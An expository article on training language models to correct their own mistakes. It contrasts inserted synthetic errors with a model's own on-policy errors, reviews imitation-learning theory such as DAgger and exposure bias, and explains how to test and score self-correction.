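# Training a model to correct its own mistakes: the gap between example errors and real ones, and on-policy remedies

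## Self-correction training and where its examples come from

Self-correction training teaches a language model to find and correct mistakes in its own output. The usual method is to train the model on many examples of mistakes followed by corrections. A model can become very good at correcting the mistakes in these examples while still failing to correct its own.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, used a program to insert errors into correct step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplication problems. For example, one step in the solution to 1234 × 5678 adds 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. The program replaced this sum with 106252, the result of carrying an extra one, then added the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct sum. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors, and the rest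 had none.

A small mathematics model from the Qwen family learned to repair 99% of the mistakes that the program inserted. To test it on the kind of mistakes such a model makes unaided, Wu and colleagues gave multiplication problems to a twin model trained only on clean solutions. They cut off the twin's working just after its first mistake and had the error-trained model continue from there. The twin's mistakes are a close stand-in for the error-trained model's own, since the two models differ only in the inserted mistakes. The repair rate fell to 40%. The model still flagged a mistake in 78% of cases, so it often noticed the bad step without managing to correct it, and in a quarter of its failures it wrote the same wrong number again. It did this in its own unaided working too, flagging a wrong sum and then repeating it. Final accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage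 points in each of the three models that Wu and colleagues trained.

Recognition means saying that a step is wrong, and correction means replacing it with a right step. Performance on the two can differ widely, as the figures of 78% and 40% show.

### How a model learns from examples

A language model works by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives a probability to each next token or action. The model cannot erase anything, so once it has written 106252, every later prediction is based on text that includes that number.

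Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to give the tokens in finished texts a higher probability. The loss, or penalty, for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to show a model mistakes, because training on a text with a wrong sum also teaches the model to write that sum. Wu and colleagues avoided this with a loss mask, which leaves chosen tokens out of the loss, so their model read the mistakes but was not trained to produce them.

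In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of copying finished text. A verifier scores each attempt, for example by checking it against a known answer or running unit tests, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

Text is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained produced it. All other text is off-policy, including text from earlier versions of the same model. In the multiplication data, both the mistakes and the corrections were off-policy. Fine-tuning usually uses off-policy text because developers prepare the dataset in advance, but they can instead sample new mistakes from the model at each stage and fine-tune on those. Each round of training changes the model, so a recorded error (a stored mistake that the model made at the start of training) is off-policy by the end. The distinction matters because of distribution shift, a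 difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use.

### Where the correction happens, and with what help

In the multiplication example, the model was supposed to stop partway through an answer and fix its mistake before continuing. Other work gives the model a second attempt after it has completed the first. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give an example from their trained model in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model's first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The model is then told that the solution may contain an error and instructed to rewrite it. On the second attempt, it replaces the 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and correctly gives the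 remainder as 3. In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call correction after a complete response "post-hoc" and correction of intermediate steps "generation-time".

Unlike a request for a second attempt, a mistake midway through an answer gives the model no hint that something may be wrong, and this seems to matter a good deal. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own reply and let 14 models without special reasoning training continue. Accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models often knew enough to fix the error but did not start to. Those errors were inserted, however. When Tsui took errors that models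 had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. He treats that range as a lower bound on how many of their own errors the models knew enough to catch.

When a model corrects its own output, it may have outside help, such as unit test results, search results, or comments from a person or another model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for cases where the model has only its own earlier output. The term describes the model in use, so training can still involve outside help. Kumar and colleagues, for example, trained with an answer checker and tested without it.

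### Two choices behind every training example

Building correction data requires choosing where the mistakes and the corrections come from. A mistake can come from a program, a person, another model, or an earlier or current version of the model in training (often called the student). A correction can come from an expert (a person or a stronger model) or from the student. Sometimes a worked solution already contains the right step, so nobody needs to write a correction.

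Published work has tried many of the pairings. Kamoi and colleagues list a 2022 project by Saunders and colleagues, in which people rewrote a model's summaries. They also list SelFee, a 2023 project by Ye and colleagues that trained Llama models on answers, feedback and revisions all generated by ChatGPT. Qu and colleagues (2024) got better answers largely from a stronger model. Kumar and colleagues first tried training on recorded mistakes, then let the model generate everything itself.

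| Who made the mistake | Who wrote the correction | Example | What is on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Nobody new: the right step comes from a worked solution | Wu and colleagues: a false carry, then the correct sum | Nothing |
| A person | A person | Illustration: a pupil's wrong sum with the teacher's correction | Nothing |
| Another model | That same model | SelFee: ChatGPT's answers and its own revisions of them | Nothing |
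| An earlier version | A person | Saunders and colleagues: people rewrite a model's summaries | Nothing |
| An earlier version | The same earlier version | Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning trials: stored wrong answers paired with stored right ones | Nothing, once training has changed the model |
| The model itself | A stronger model | Qu and colleagues: better answers to the model's failed attempts | The mistake |
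| The model itself | The model itself | Kumar and colleagues, reinforcement learning: two new attempts at each problem | The mistake and the correction |

The pairings with nothing on-policy are mostly the ones that are convenient to produce. A program can insert a hundred thousand errors overnight and record where each one is. Asking another language model to insert them takes little effort and might produce more natural errors, but when Wu and colleagues tried it, the models often flagged the mistake while inserting it, or inserted one that looked implausible.

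### Why prompting was not enough

The obvious first approach was to ask a model to correct its answers without training it to do so. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer grade-school word problems, review its answers, and answer again. Its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.1% after one round and to 74.7% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the word problems after two rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy. When GPT-3.5 changed its answer to a word problem, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

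Huang and colleagues found ordinary explanations for the gains that earlier papers had reported. Some papers had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, which raises GPT-3.5's score on the word problems to 84.3% but also prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Another had started from a poor first prompt. With a better prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% on a constrained writing task, and the round of self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

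The survey by Kamoi and colleagues similarly found that no earlier work had shown reliable intrinsic self-correction from prompting alone in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is far easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Models corrected their answers well when they had reliable feedback, so the survey concluded that the main difficulty was producing that feedback. It also found that fine-tuning could help, though many of the projects it covered had used more than 100,000 training examples.

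It was plausible that training would work, because the models had seen very little self-correction to imitate. People who write example answers for training tend to write them without mistakes. Tsui counted words that often open a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in several widely used fine-tuning datasets, and the median example contained none.

### How far reasoning models have changed this

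Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often reconsider earlier steps as they go. They learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning or by imitating models trained that way. Reasoning models and other recent models correct themselves more than the models of 2023 did, but the improvement is uneven.

Asking a model for a second attempt now helps on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five recent models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A second attempt removed about two thirds of the errors on average and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. A proposed solution to a SAT problem is easy to check, so this result fits the exception that Kamoi and colleagues had already described. On expert-level multiple-choice questions,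 Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it repaired 10.6% of the answers and spoiled 9.3%. Strong models may also have less to gain. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and so harder to correct, but with so few models compared, this is still a guess.

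*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, including some reasoning models. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 trials on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school word problems and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the 1,319 word problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones, although a token limit had cut off about half of its first attempts. Some of the gains may not come entirely from better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on the word problems, but 17.4% is so low for that model that formatting or length limits may have hurt its first pass.

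Most of the apparent rethinking within a single long answer changes nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to mathematics problems. Over 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and mostly under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Two other papers provide smaller pieces of supporting evidence. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format. *FoE* (2026) found that when reasoning models wrote more than one solution within an answer, the later solutions contained more fake corrections and refusals to correct than real corrections.

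However, these counts start at a finished answer or solution, so they exclude any mistake a model fixes before its first answer. Reasoning models may be better at fixing those mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, which rewards pattern recognition more, the ordinary models recovered more often.

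The reasoning models Tsui tested also showed little or no gap between correcting an error in the user's message and correcting the same error in their own reply. Adding "Wait" brought the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 to 90.2% accuracy on his tests, against 90.8% for its reasoning counterpart R1, which suggests that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to recheck its work. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found robust repair even in models without long-reasoning training, so the ability may predate reasoning models. But both results come from inserted errors, which the multiplication model also repaired 99% of the time, and they may not carry over to errors that models make themselves.

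## Why practice on other mistakes may not carry over

The multiplication model repairs 99% of inserted mistakes and 40% of its twin's mistakes. Each rate is an average over flawed prefixes. A flawed prefix is an output cut off after a mistake, and the model must continue from there. The two rates differ because they are averages over different sets of prefixes.

Let p stand for a flawed prefix and ℓ(p) for the model's loss on the right continuation. Let q be the source of the training mistakes, so that q(p) is the share of the training data with prefix p. Let m(p) be the share of p among the mistakes that the model itself makes in use. Then, summing over all flawed prefixes:

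training loss = Σ q(p) ℓ(p)

loss in use = Σ m(p) ℓ(p)

Training lowers the first sum, but it lowers the second only to the extent that the two sets of prefixes overlap or that skill learned on one prefix transfers to another. The difference between the two sums is Σ (m(p) − q(p)) ℓ(p), which is zero if q and m match or if the model does equally well on every prefix.

The same arithmetic applies to repair rates. Suppose a model repairs type A errors 95% of the time and type B errors 30% of the time. The training source supplies 90% A and 10% B, but the model's own errors are 20% A and 80% B. On mistakes from the training source, the repair rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%. On the model's own mistakes, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%. Testing on held-out examples from the dataset would not reveal the problem, because those examples also come from q.

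### Four ways the mistakes can differ

In the simplest case, the training data lacks a type of error altogether. A program that creates example errors only by inserting false carries into arithmetic will never produce a misread question or a forgotten condition.

The data may instead contain every type of error the model makes, but in the wrong proportions, as in the invented example. If the model's capacity or training time is limited, most of it will then go to learning to correct errors the model rarely makes.

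The wrong step can also be the same while the text around it differs. Suppose a program inserts 9872 + 86380 = 106252 into working where the model would normally have added correctly. The model gives those digits a low probability when it reads them, but when it writes the same wrong sum itself, it has usually given them a fairly high probability. Training on inserted errors could therefore teach a model to flag numbers it finds unlikely, which would do little to help it catch its own errors. This is a conjecture, and it cannot fully explain the results for multiplication, because the error-trained model still flagged 78% of its twin's mistakes.

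Finally, the model's errors change during training. If the model learns from recorded errors to stop making type A errors, nearly all its remaining errors will be type B, but the dataset will still consist mostly of type A errors.

Reweighting, which makes some examples count for more in the loss, helps with only some of this.

| Difference | Does reweighting cure it? | Does more data from the same source cure it? | What would |
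|---|---|---|---|
| Missing error types | No, there is nothing to weight | No | A source that produces those types |
| Wrong proportions | Yes, if the rare type has enough examples | Partly: the rare type gains examples, but the proportions stay wrong | Reweighting, or collecting more of the rare type |
| Same step, different context | Not if the weights go by error type alone | Only if the source sometimes produces the right contexts | Mistakes left in the model's own working |
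| Errors that change during training | Only for small changes | No | New samples from the current model |

Even where reweighting works, it reduces the effective sample size. In the invented example, each A error would get a weight of 0.22 and each B error a weight of 8. In a set of 1,000 examples, the 100 B errors would then carry 80% of the weight, and by the usual formula the set would be worth about 155 equally weighted examples. The developer also has to know how often the model makes each type of error. Finding out requires sampling from the model, which already gives the developer a collection of the model's own errors.

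A more exact method for recorded errors weights each text by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. If the current model gives each token a probability only 5% higher, a 200-token text gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such texts outweigh the rest. Weighting also cannot add errors that the older model never made.

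### The rival explanation: missing ability

A simpler explanation also fits the same numbers. A model makes most of its mistakes at steps it is bad at, and it will often get those steps wrong again, whereas a program inserts mistakes anywhere, including at the many steps the model handles well.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 90% of steps are easy and the model gets them right 99% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and it gets them right half the time. Suppose also that it detects every mistake and redoes the step with its usual chance of success. It then corrects 94% of mistakes inserted at random steps, but only 57% of its own, because about 85% of its own mistakes fall on hard steps. The gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the steps, since the model redoes a given step equally well whether or not the mistake was its own. Training on mistakes that perfectly matched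 its own would leave the rate at 57%, unless the corrections also taught the model how to do the hard steps.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The models that Tsui tested caught at most 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors even when the errors appeared in a user's message, so they may have been unable to catch many of those errors in any context. The multiplication model may also have flagged a wrong sum and then written it again because it was weak at that particular sum.

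The two explanations are hard to separate by training alone. If an expert corrects the model's own mistakes, the data includes both the flawed prefixes the model produces and demonstrations of steps it cannot do, so an improvement could come from either. Having the model retry the same step from correct working is more informative. If it reliably succeeds there but fails after its own mistake, it has the ability, and something about the flawed prefix is interfering.

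### How one mistake leads to others

So far each prefix has contained one mistake. In a long answer, a mistake also changes the text the model continues from, which may lead to further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in imitation learning, where a student learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, they showed that the gap between the student's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the length of the task.

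Their student trains only on the expert's demonstrations and then performs a task of T steps alone. For a language model, a step might be a line of working, and the state it faces is the text so far. On the states that the expert visits, the student departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of e per step. Each step costs between 0 and 1. For an expert that always makes the same choice in the same state, the argument runs as follows:

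1. Until its first departure, the student sees only states that the expert would also have reached, so its error rate from training applies.
2. The probability that the first departure comes at a given step is no more than the error rate at that step. Over the whole task these rates add up to T × e.
3. After a departure, the student may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Training sets no limit on its errors there, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, at most T in total.
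4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T, or T²e.

With e = 0.01 and T = 20, the bound is 4 bad steps. The student reaches it if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 20% chance of a mistake there that spoils all 20 steps. If the risk is 1% at every step and the student never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of bad steps is about 2. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 0.2. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the bound from 4 to 16, but raises the expected number for isolated mistakes only from 0.2 to 0.4.

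The worst case occurs only if the student never recovers from a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems where the quadratic growth does occur, including a sequence-prediction problem by Kääriäinen. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.9 mistakes for the same e and T.

### Asking the expert about the student's own states

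The same paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the student actually gets into. It works like this:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a student on them.
2. Let the student perform the task, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
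4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new student on the whole.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the steps so that a poor first student does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. The student's mistakes are on-policy when they are collected, but the expert's corrections are off-policy.

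The guarantee for a student trained this way depends on recoverability, which Ross and colleagues measure with a number u, the most that a single wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the student performs the first part of the task and the expert finishes it, moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the student would depart from the expert's choice at that step. That happens with probability e on average and adds at most u. Going from a task done entirely by the expert to one done entirely by the student takes T such moves, so the extra cost is at most uTe.

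If e is still 0.01 and u is 2, the bound for 20 steps is 0.4. For an error in a sum, u may be about that size if the expert can notice the error and redo the line. For an agent that deletes the only copy of a file, u may be close to 20. The bound then returns to about 4, so DAgger offers no better guarantee than plain imitation.

The e in this bound also differs from the earlier one because it is measured on the states the student visits. It may be well above 0.01 if those states are harder. The formal result for DAgger adds a small remainder and assumes that the expert can label any state the student reaches, that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and that training has run for enough rounds. Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. Missing ability limits DAgger too, because e stays high however many rounds there are if no student of the given kind can learn the expert's corrections.

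DAgger did well in practice on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a student that learned only from a person's laps did not improve when given more laps, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so students trained only on its play often got stuck right up against one, a position the expert was never in. Students trained by DAgger and similar methods also got stuck, but they then received the expert's advice for that position and learned to get out.

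Later work has applied the method to language-model agents, and the reasoning behind it is still standard. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) says the reason for letting a student act during training is that the student reaches different states from the expert.

### When plain imitation may be enough

The quadratic bound is less general than researchers long assumed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use in supervised fine-tuning. They proved that the performance gap between the learner and the expert can grow only in proportion to T. Earlier theory had required querying an expert to achieve this linear growth.

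Their proof uses the chance that the student departs from the expert anywhere in the task. If that chance is 1% across all 20 steps, the extra cost is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The older analysis held the error rate per step fixed as tasks got longer. But if a student uses the same parameters at every step, it also learns more from a longer demonstration. Under the right conditions, the chance of any departure falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the task is. The T²e bound still holds, but e is smaller for longer tasks.

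The conditions are that the student can represent the expert exactly, that it shares parameters across steps, and that the expert is deterministic. Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no method that queries the expert can do better in general. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, share parameters across steps, but the other two conditions are less certain to hold. An expert that samples its text is not deterministic, and the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with T² whether or not the student can query the expert. A small student may also be unable to represent a much larger expert, and the error from this mismatch can then grow with the length of the task again, depending on how the mismatch is measured.

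Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It grew when a small transformer had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

The guarantee relies on the student rarely departing from the expert. It does not ensure that the student will act sensibly after a departure, and for self-correction this limit matters more than the guarantee's rate. Foster and colleagues expect interaction with the expert to help in some practical problems. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second. A student that learns only from demonstrations needs a very large number of them, because it has to master the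 first step. With DAgger, a student can get the first step wrong, learn the simple correction and match the expert after a few episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that learning to correct a mistake can be much easier than learning to avoid it.

### The same concern in text generation

Language models have a version of this problem even without self-correction training. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing, but in use it predicts from tokens it has generated. The supposed harm from this mismatch, with small errors building up as the text goes on, is called exposure bias.

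It is not clear how serious the harm is. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text to continue. If errors built up, the model's continuations of its own text should have been much worse, especially when that text was long. Human raters scored them only about 1% lower for quality and 3% lower for consistency with what came before, and the difference did not clearly grow as the text to be continued got longer.

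The model even coped with badly damaged text. When it was given real text with the words shuffled, its continuations scored 6 to 10% worse on an automatic measure, but the effect faded as it wrote more. The published version of the paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021), calls this self-recovery.

Recovery here means returning to fluent prose, which is much easier than reaching a correct answer. One continuation of the model's own text made an air force officer chief flying instructor at "Moth City". Such a sentence can score well for quality whether or not it is true, and nothing later in the article depends on it. In multiplication, however, a wrong partial sum makes the final answer wrong unless the model goes back and corrects it. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) also disputes the conclusion that the problem is mild for text. It reports that errors do accumulate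 during generation and worsen the output, and that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts given text, fails to capture this.

Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. During training, it randomly replaces some correct earlier tokens with tokens sampled from the model, but the model must still predict the original next token. That target can be wrong after the replacement. Suppose the reference answer reads "She spent 6 dollars and kept 4", and the model's own token "kept" replaces "spent". The next target is still "6", so the model learns to write that she kept 6 dollars. With DAgger, the expert would see the changed text and could give "4" as the target.

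Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens*, add that switching between generation and training at every token is too slow for large models. One of the two alternatives they tried prepares the mixed texts in batches between rounds of training and replaces only a fifth of the tokens, which limits the problem of wrong targets but doesn't remove it.

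Their other method comes closer to DAgger but needs no outside expert. The model writes an answer, then sees the reference answer and predicts again what each token of its own answer should have been. Where a new prediction differs from the original token, it becomes a training target, and a loss mask leaves out all the other tokens. In one example, the model calculated 3 × 160,000 + 2,000 as 484,000, and the new target changed the second 4 to a 2. Cen and colleagues report better overall results on summarization, general questions and mathematics than with ordinary fine-tuning. But the target in the arithmetic example replaces the wrong digit, so it teaches the model to avoid the error rather than to notice it afterwards and write a correction.

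### Learning from another agent's experience

In reinforcement learning, *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent learns as well from a very similar agent's data as from its own. The study used 31 tasks involving movement, object handling and simple games. An "active" agent acted and learned from the results. A "tandem" agent, a design from Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), never acted during training but received the same data in the same order. The two differed only in their random starting weights. A "passive" agent had access to all of the active agent's data from the start.

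The tandem and passive agents generally did worse. All three learned a world model, an internal simulator of the task, and trained their policies inside it. When the active agent's world model was wrong about a promising course of action, the agent tried it and collected data that corrected the model. The other two could not do this, so their policies came to rely on errors in their simulators and led them into unfamiliar states. In a maze task, the typical place on the active agent's final path appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 37 times for the tandem agent, which had learned from the same data.

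This is a reason to be cautious about using a sibling model's mistakes in place of the student's own, but the comparison is loose. The agents started from unrelated random weights, whereas two language models fine-tuned from the same base model start out almost identical. Supervised fine-tuning also has no simulator whose errors a policy could exploit. Performance may therefore drop much less when a model trains on a sibling's mistakes.

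Chen and colleagues also found that offline agents needed little experience of their own. They let an offline agent act for itself at moments when its world model was doing badly, and it caught up with the active agent after new interactions equal to 6% of its original dataset. Adding data from an agent that had explored widely also reduced the problem, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance.

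## How to test whether a model corrects its own mistakes

The most direct test stops a model just after it has made a mistake and lets it carry on from there. Wu and colleagues got their repair rates of 99% and 40% in this way. The cut-and-continue test has six steps:

1. Sample the model's answers to problems with known solutions, using the same settings as in normal use.
2. Find the first wrong step in each answer, and set aside the answers that have none.
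3. Cut the text directly after the wrong step, so that the wrong step stays in.
4. Put the cut text back into the model's own turn, leave the turn open, and let the model continue. With a reasoning model, the text goes inside the thinking section.
5. Score recognition and correction separately.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with inserted errors and recorded errors, and compare the rates.

Step 4 needs some randomness. A model that always picks its most probable token will continue its own text as it did the first time, so the test would only reproduce the original answer. Wu and colleagues could always pick the most probable token because their mistakes came from a twin model. When the mistakes are the model's own, sampling several continuations from each cut is better. The tester should also keep the answers in which the model later repaired its mistake, because keeping only those with a wrong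 final answer removes the successful corrections before the test begins.

Finding the first wrong step is easy in multiplication, where a program can recompute every line. In less regular tasks, a person or a stronger model has to label the steps. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, did not use step labels. They took failed answers by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from a 2026 mathematics competition and cut each answer at ten evenly spaced points. They sampled 16 continuations from each cut and counted how many reached the right answer. In the examples they show, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. The drop marks roughly where the answer went wrong, but finding it takes 160 continuations per answer.

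### What to score and what to compare

Wu and colleagues counted a correction only if the next step was the exact phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and the step after that was right. Repairs that came several lines later or without an announcement did not count. Their scoring also did not penalize needless corrections of steps that were already right. A tester can measure those by cutting some answers off after a correct step. A model that flags 80% of wrong steps but also 60% of right ones has learned to announce mistakes more than to detect them.

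Many studies score only the final answer, which is simpler but does not measure whether the model corrected its mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer even though an inserted error has corrupted their visible reasoning. The model may have corrected the error without saying so, or it may have ignored its working and solved the problem again. One variant of the experiment helps distinguish these explanations by hiding the question, so that the model has only the corrupted working to answer from.

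Final-answer scores also need a baseline, because even a model that recovers from every mistake will fail some problems. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) measures recovery as the gap between a model's accuracy with an inserted thought and its accuracy without one. The gap varies a good deal. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave reasoning models a wrong first step and found that accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%. Silver and colleagues found that the reasoning model R1's accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 96.4% to 89.3%, while that of the much smaller Command R7B, an ordinary chat model, fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. The robust repair they report therefore occurs mostly in the larger models.

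The text before a mistake can affect the result as much as the mistake does. Silver and colleagues had another model insert errors into openings written either by the tested model or by a different model. They call the first condition "on-policy", although the tested model wrote only the opening and not the error. QwQ, a reasoning model, reached the right answer in 66.4% of cases after its own opening and in 24.0% after the other model's. It seems to need text in its usual style to start checking itself. Llama-3.3-70B did about equally well with both, at 43.1% and 46.4%. A low score on another model's recorded errors may therefore come from unfamiliar style, even if the errors are easy to fix.

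A fairer comparison uses the same problem and the same start to the answer. The tester can cut the model's answer just before its mistake and make three versions: one with the model's own wrong step, one with a different wrong step, and one with nothing added, to check that the model can do the step at all. Silver and colleagues suggest that testers who can see the model's token probabilities insert wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability. They could not do this through the commercial services they used, and they warn that their inserted errors may have made recovery artificially easy.

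Many commercial services do not let a tester write text into the model's turn, so the tester has to put the flawed prefix in the user's message instead. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports that results obtained this way deviated from its main findings, and advises against the substitution.

### Scoring a second attempt

Kumar and colleagues use five numbers to test a model that finishes one answer and then gives another. First accuracy and second accuracy are the shares of problems the model gets right on each attempt, and the net gain is second accuracy minus first accuracy. The fix rate is the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the break rate is the share that go from right to wrong. The net gain equals the fix rate minus the break rate.

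In this invented example, a model attempts 100 problems twice:

| | Second attempt right | Second attempt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| First attempt wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

First accuracy is 60%, second accuracy is 64%, and the net gain is 4 points. A model that fixed 4 answers and broke none would have the same net gain, but the model in the table fixed 12 wrong answers and broke 8 right ones. Someone who relied on its first attempts would regard those 8 as new errors. The gain is also too small to trust with so few problems, because its 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. The model that Kumar and colleagues trained gained 4.4 points on 500 problems, from 29 fixes and 7 breaks, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 2.3 points.

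Papers also divide by different totals. The model in the table fixed 12% of all problems, which is 30% of its wrong first attempts. Kumar and colleagues' model fixed 5.8% of all problems, which is 14.5% of the 40% it first got wrong. They report the 14.5% alongside a fall from 15.8% to 1.4% in the "proportion of correct answers" that the model changed, but those last two figures are shares of all problems. As shares of right first attempts, they would be about 30% and 2.3%.

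Two-attempt tests can also compare how well a model corrects its own errors and recorded ones, by giving it a stored first attempt in place of its own. Kumar and colleagues did this with mathematics answers from the untrained model and with programs by an older model, PaLM 2. They found that a model can get better at correcting stored attempts while getting worse at correcting its own.

### Better models keep harder errors

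A model's fix rate depends on which errors it has left to fix. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, 30 through slips in calculation and 10 through misreading the question. It corrects 40% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings, which is 13 errors, or 32.5% of its wrong answers. Further training then removes 25 of the slips and changes nothing else. At the same rates, the model corrects 3 of the remaining 15 errors, or 20%. Measured over all 100 problems, its fix rate falls from 13% to 3%. The model is as good as before at correcting each kind of error, but someone comparing only the overall rates would conclude that training had damaged its ability to self-correct.

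This may partly explain why DeepSeek, a stronger model, did worse in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%. The rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude, 26.8% and 29.1%, both fall within that interval, so the models' true correction rates may not differ.

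Reporting the rate for each type of error avoids most of the problem, provided that someone other than the model assigns the types. Another option is to test both versions on the same flawed prefixes. At most one version will have made those errors itself, so it is best to have each version continue from both its own errors and the other's.

### Hints and extra tries

Kumar and colleagues' instruction for the second attempt begins "There might be an error in the solution above". They gave it after both right and wrong answers, so it did not reveal which answers were wrong, but it did tell the model to look for errors. A recognition rate measured with such a prompt is weak evidence of whether the model would have checked its work unprompted. The break rate captures some of the harm the prompt does, since a model that responds to the hint by changing every answer will also spoil its right ones.

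A model can also correct mistakes that it fails to recognize. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude-3-Haiku judged only 10.1% of its wrong solutions to be wrong when asked, yet it corrected 29.1% of them when told to verify and fix its work. The paper suggests that models can fix errors by accident when they solve the problem again.

For this reason, a second attempt needs to be compared with a fresh one made without seeing the first. Suppose that fresh attempts at the 100 problems in the table would also solve 12 of the 40 failures. Then reading the first answer did not raise the fix rate. But a fresh attempt has the same expected accuracy as the first, so it would also break about 12 right answers. The second attempt broke only 8, so its whole net gain comes from breaking fewer right answers.

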